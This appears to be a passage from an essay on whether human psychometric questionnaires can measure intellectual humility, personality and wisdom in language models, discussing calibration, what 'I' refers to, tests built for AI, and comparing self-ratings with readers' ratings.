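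A good reply in defence of the item about learning is that even a user who knows little about medicine knows where it hurts, what happened yesterday and what they want from the conversation. *Imagining and building wise machines* defines intellectual humility as awareness of what one does and doesn't know, and lists deference to others' expertise as a separate process. A model could therefore know that it is better informed about drugs and still ask the patient about side effects. "More to learn" could refer to total knowledge or to what the model needs from this particular user, and the answer may differ between the two. Failing to ask would be stronger evidence of arrogance than the model's answer to the item.

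A researcher could avoid the problem by scoring accuracy instead of modesty. The model would estimate how often its answers in some field are better than a typical user's, and the researcher would measure how often they really are:

overclaiming = estimated percentage − measured percentage

Suppose three models each do better 90 percent of the time, and their estimates of that rate are 50, 90 and 99 percent. The first underrates itself by 40 points, the second is accurate, and the third overrates itself by 9 points. The usual scoring would treat the first as the humblest. If humility means awareness of one's limits, the second is humbler, because underrating oneself by 40 points is also a mistake about one's limits. This method requires a record of performance, so it lacks the main convenience of a questionnaire.

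### Who "I" refers to

When a language model rates a statement about itself, "I" could refer to the weights (the numbers that training produced), the assistant character they usually generate, or the current conversation. This matters for the item "I have at times changed opinions that were important to me", whose full wording adds that someone had shown the respondent to be wrong.

| "I" refers to | Accurate answer | Evidence |
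|---|---|---|
| The weights | disagree, since ordinary conversations don't change them | how the system works |
| The assistant character | depends on how often it revises its answers | many conversations with the usual settings |
| This conversation | disagree if the questionnaire comes first, though a later correction could change that | the transcript |

A claim about humility meant for users should normally be about the assistant character, because that is what users encounter. Calling the weights humble would make little sense, because they can also produce an arrogant character on request. A single conversation is too short to show a general tendency.

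*Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025) shows that chatbots are inconsistent about whether their questionnaire answers describe themselves or a typical human. In May 2024, the researchers gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Gemini Advanced, ten times each in English and in Polish. In early trials the chatbots tended to answer like a typical person, so the researchers added an instruction to answer "according to who or what you are". After each questionnaire they asked, "Do these answers characterize you?" Sometimes a chatbot said no and explained that its ratings described a typical human. The researchers then kept asking until it confirmed that it was answering as a chatbot.

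ChatGPT-3.5 replaced its first answers in one of the ten English trials and five of the ten Polish ones. When ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced switched from answering as a person to answering as a chatbot, their self-ratings became higher for emotional stability and conscientiousness and lower for extraversion and agreeableness. The same system could therefore produce two different profiles within one conversation, and a researcher who collected only the first would have mistaken a description of people for a description of the chatbot.

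The second set of answers isn't necessarily more authentic. The researchers stopped asking when they got the confirmation they wanted, and chatbots often change their answers when questioned repeatedly. The researchers ask which of the two is the "real" personality but don't answer the question. All four systems are out of date, and the questionnaire had no humility scale. But the ambiguity comes from the word "I", which is just as common in humility items. It would probably affect the items about feeling attacked most. At a minimum, a prompt should tell the model whom the ratings should describe.

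### Tests made for models and traits as patterns in text

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests for AI. They argue that psychologists calibrated the test items on people, not models, and that the construct itself may not apply to models because psychologists derived it from differences among people with bodies and social lives. Traits such as anxiety may mean nothing for models, and some useful traits of models may have no human equivalent. They also allow that some traits may overlap, so their position doesn't rule out a trait in models that resembles humility.

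Their best argument is that hardly any result of the usual studies could have counted as evidence that the trait doesn't apply to models. If a model's average is close to the human one, researchers call the model human-like, and if it is far away, they say the model has a different personality. A humility study has the same weakness if researchers interpret a high score as humility and a low one as arrogance, because either way they assume that the model has some level of humility. A better study would state in advance which results would show that the scale doesn't work.

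Tests made for AI also have problems, which the paper lists as open questions. Calibrating a test requires a representative sample of the population, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's.

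The "synthetic" traits of Serapio-García and colleagues are only patterns in the text a model produces, so using them avoids the question of whether the traits exist in the model. This is a sensible way to describe models, much as a reader can call a novel's narrator arrogant without asking whether the narrator exists. But it changes what a questionnaire can measure. Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measurement, in which a trait produces the answers, from formative measurement, in which the answers are combined to define the trait. A price index is formative because it summarises prices and doesn't cause them. If humility is a pattern in a model's text, and the ratings are part of that text, then humility can't cause the ratings, and Borsboom's causal condition fails. The score may still be a useful index, but 22 ratings are a very small and unusual sample of what a model writes,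 and its replies to objections would be a better one.

### Wisdom as a function or as the result of a life

*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues, defines wisdom by its function, as the ability to deal with intractable problems, such as those involving goals that can't be compared, outcomes whose probabilities nobody can know, or unfamiliar circumstances. People manage these problems with simple strategies and with metacognition, the ability to monitor those strategies and choose between them. For example, a doctor needs to be able to trust their own judgment and to trust better-informed experts, and to recognise which strategy fits the case. For a machine, metacognition would mean modelling its own computations and using that model to improve later ones. This definition of wisdom doesn't require a body, feelings or a past.

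According to the paper, however, machine wisdom probably wouldn't closely resemble human wisdom. Much of human metacognition exists to save scarce resources such as working memory, which machines have far more of. People also rely on other people's knowledge. A rating scheme based on wise people could therefore penalise a machine for skipping a shortcut it doesn't need. The functional definition is also hard to apply, because it requires success at problems that often have no agreed solution.

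In *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model can be wise only to a very limited extent. They see wisdom as something that develops over a life that involves a body, emotions, relationships and a search for purpose. Their central idea is "resonance", the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's term for an exchange with the world that changes both the person and their surroundings. On this view, a model that gives excellent advice about grief still lacks what makes a person wise about it, because the model has never lost anyone.

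Their survey does little to support this. They asked people to recall and describe an experience of resonance, and 144 completed the questionnaire. Respondents mentioned nature, personal growth, empathy, community and communication. But the survey introduced the idea of resonance before asking about it, so it can't show that wisdom requires resonance or that machines lack it. The case against machine wisdom has to rest on the philosophical argument.

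That argument depends on whether a lived life is part of what wisdom is or only how people usually acquire it. If it is part of wisdom, no performance could make a model wise, but if it is only the usual route, a model might become wise in another way, and researchers would have to test whether it had. Webster's definition makes lived experience part of wisdom, since it describes wisdom as the use of critical life experiences to help oneself and others develop. The Berlin researchers' idea of general wisdom is closer to the second view, so a model could lack wisdom in Webster's sense and have it in theirs.

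Part of this disagreement may be about how people want to use the word "wise". Zhao describes nineteenth-century campaigners who argued that housework was labour and should give wives a share of the household's property. No measurement could have settled whether housework counted as labour, but the choice still rested on reasons about what labour is and why it matters. Deciding whether to call a machine wise may be similar. Someone choosing an adviser may care mainly about the quality of the advice, while someone looking for a companion who understands grief may reasonably care whether the machine has ever grieved.

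Intellectual humility depends less on this choice, because recognising that an answer may be wrong doesn't obviously require a body or a personal history. The objection that a model has no body therefore applies to the questionnaire items about feeling small, but hardly to knowing one's limits.

### What a scale written for models can settle

A human questionnaire may fail to predict a model's behaviour because it uses the wrong concepts, as a question about luxury goods probably does, or because the model is poor at describing itself. The scale Contreras wrote for models helps to separate these explanations. Its scores also mostly failed to predict behaviour, which suggests that models' self-descriptions are unreliable even when the questions suit them.

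This doesn't show that the human concepts were right, since both explanations may be true. It also doesn't show that Contreras found the right concepts for models, because the five factors came from the models' self-ratings. If models describe themselves badly, the factors may reflect how they talk about themselves and not how their behaviour differs. A researcher could avoid this by first finding which habits vary together in models' replies, then writing items about them.

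Comparing self-ratings with readers' ratings for both kinds of concept would separate the explanations better.

| | The model rates itself | Readers rate its replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human humility | Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale | How humble are these replies? |
| Habits of models | items on hedging or correcting errors | How often do these replies hedge or correct errors? |

If readers agree about how humble a model's replies are, and the model keeps its rank among other models in new situations, the human concept works as a description of conduct, even if the model's self-ratings are useless. If readers agree about hedging and corrections but not about humility, the human concept is probably too vague for models. If readers agree in both rows but the self-ratings match their ratings in neither, the problem is how the model describes itself. Contreras made the bottom-row comparison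 for other habits, but nobody seems to have made the top-row comparison with a humility scale.

Even a clear result would leave Borsboom's question open. Readers might agree that a model is humble, but its corrections, questions and stated doubts could come from a single disposition or from separate habits learned in post-training. Researchers could test this by training a model to correct its arithmetic errors and checking whether it also becomes more willing to reconsider its marriage advice.
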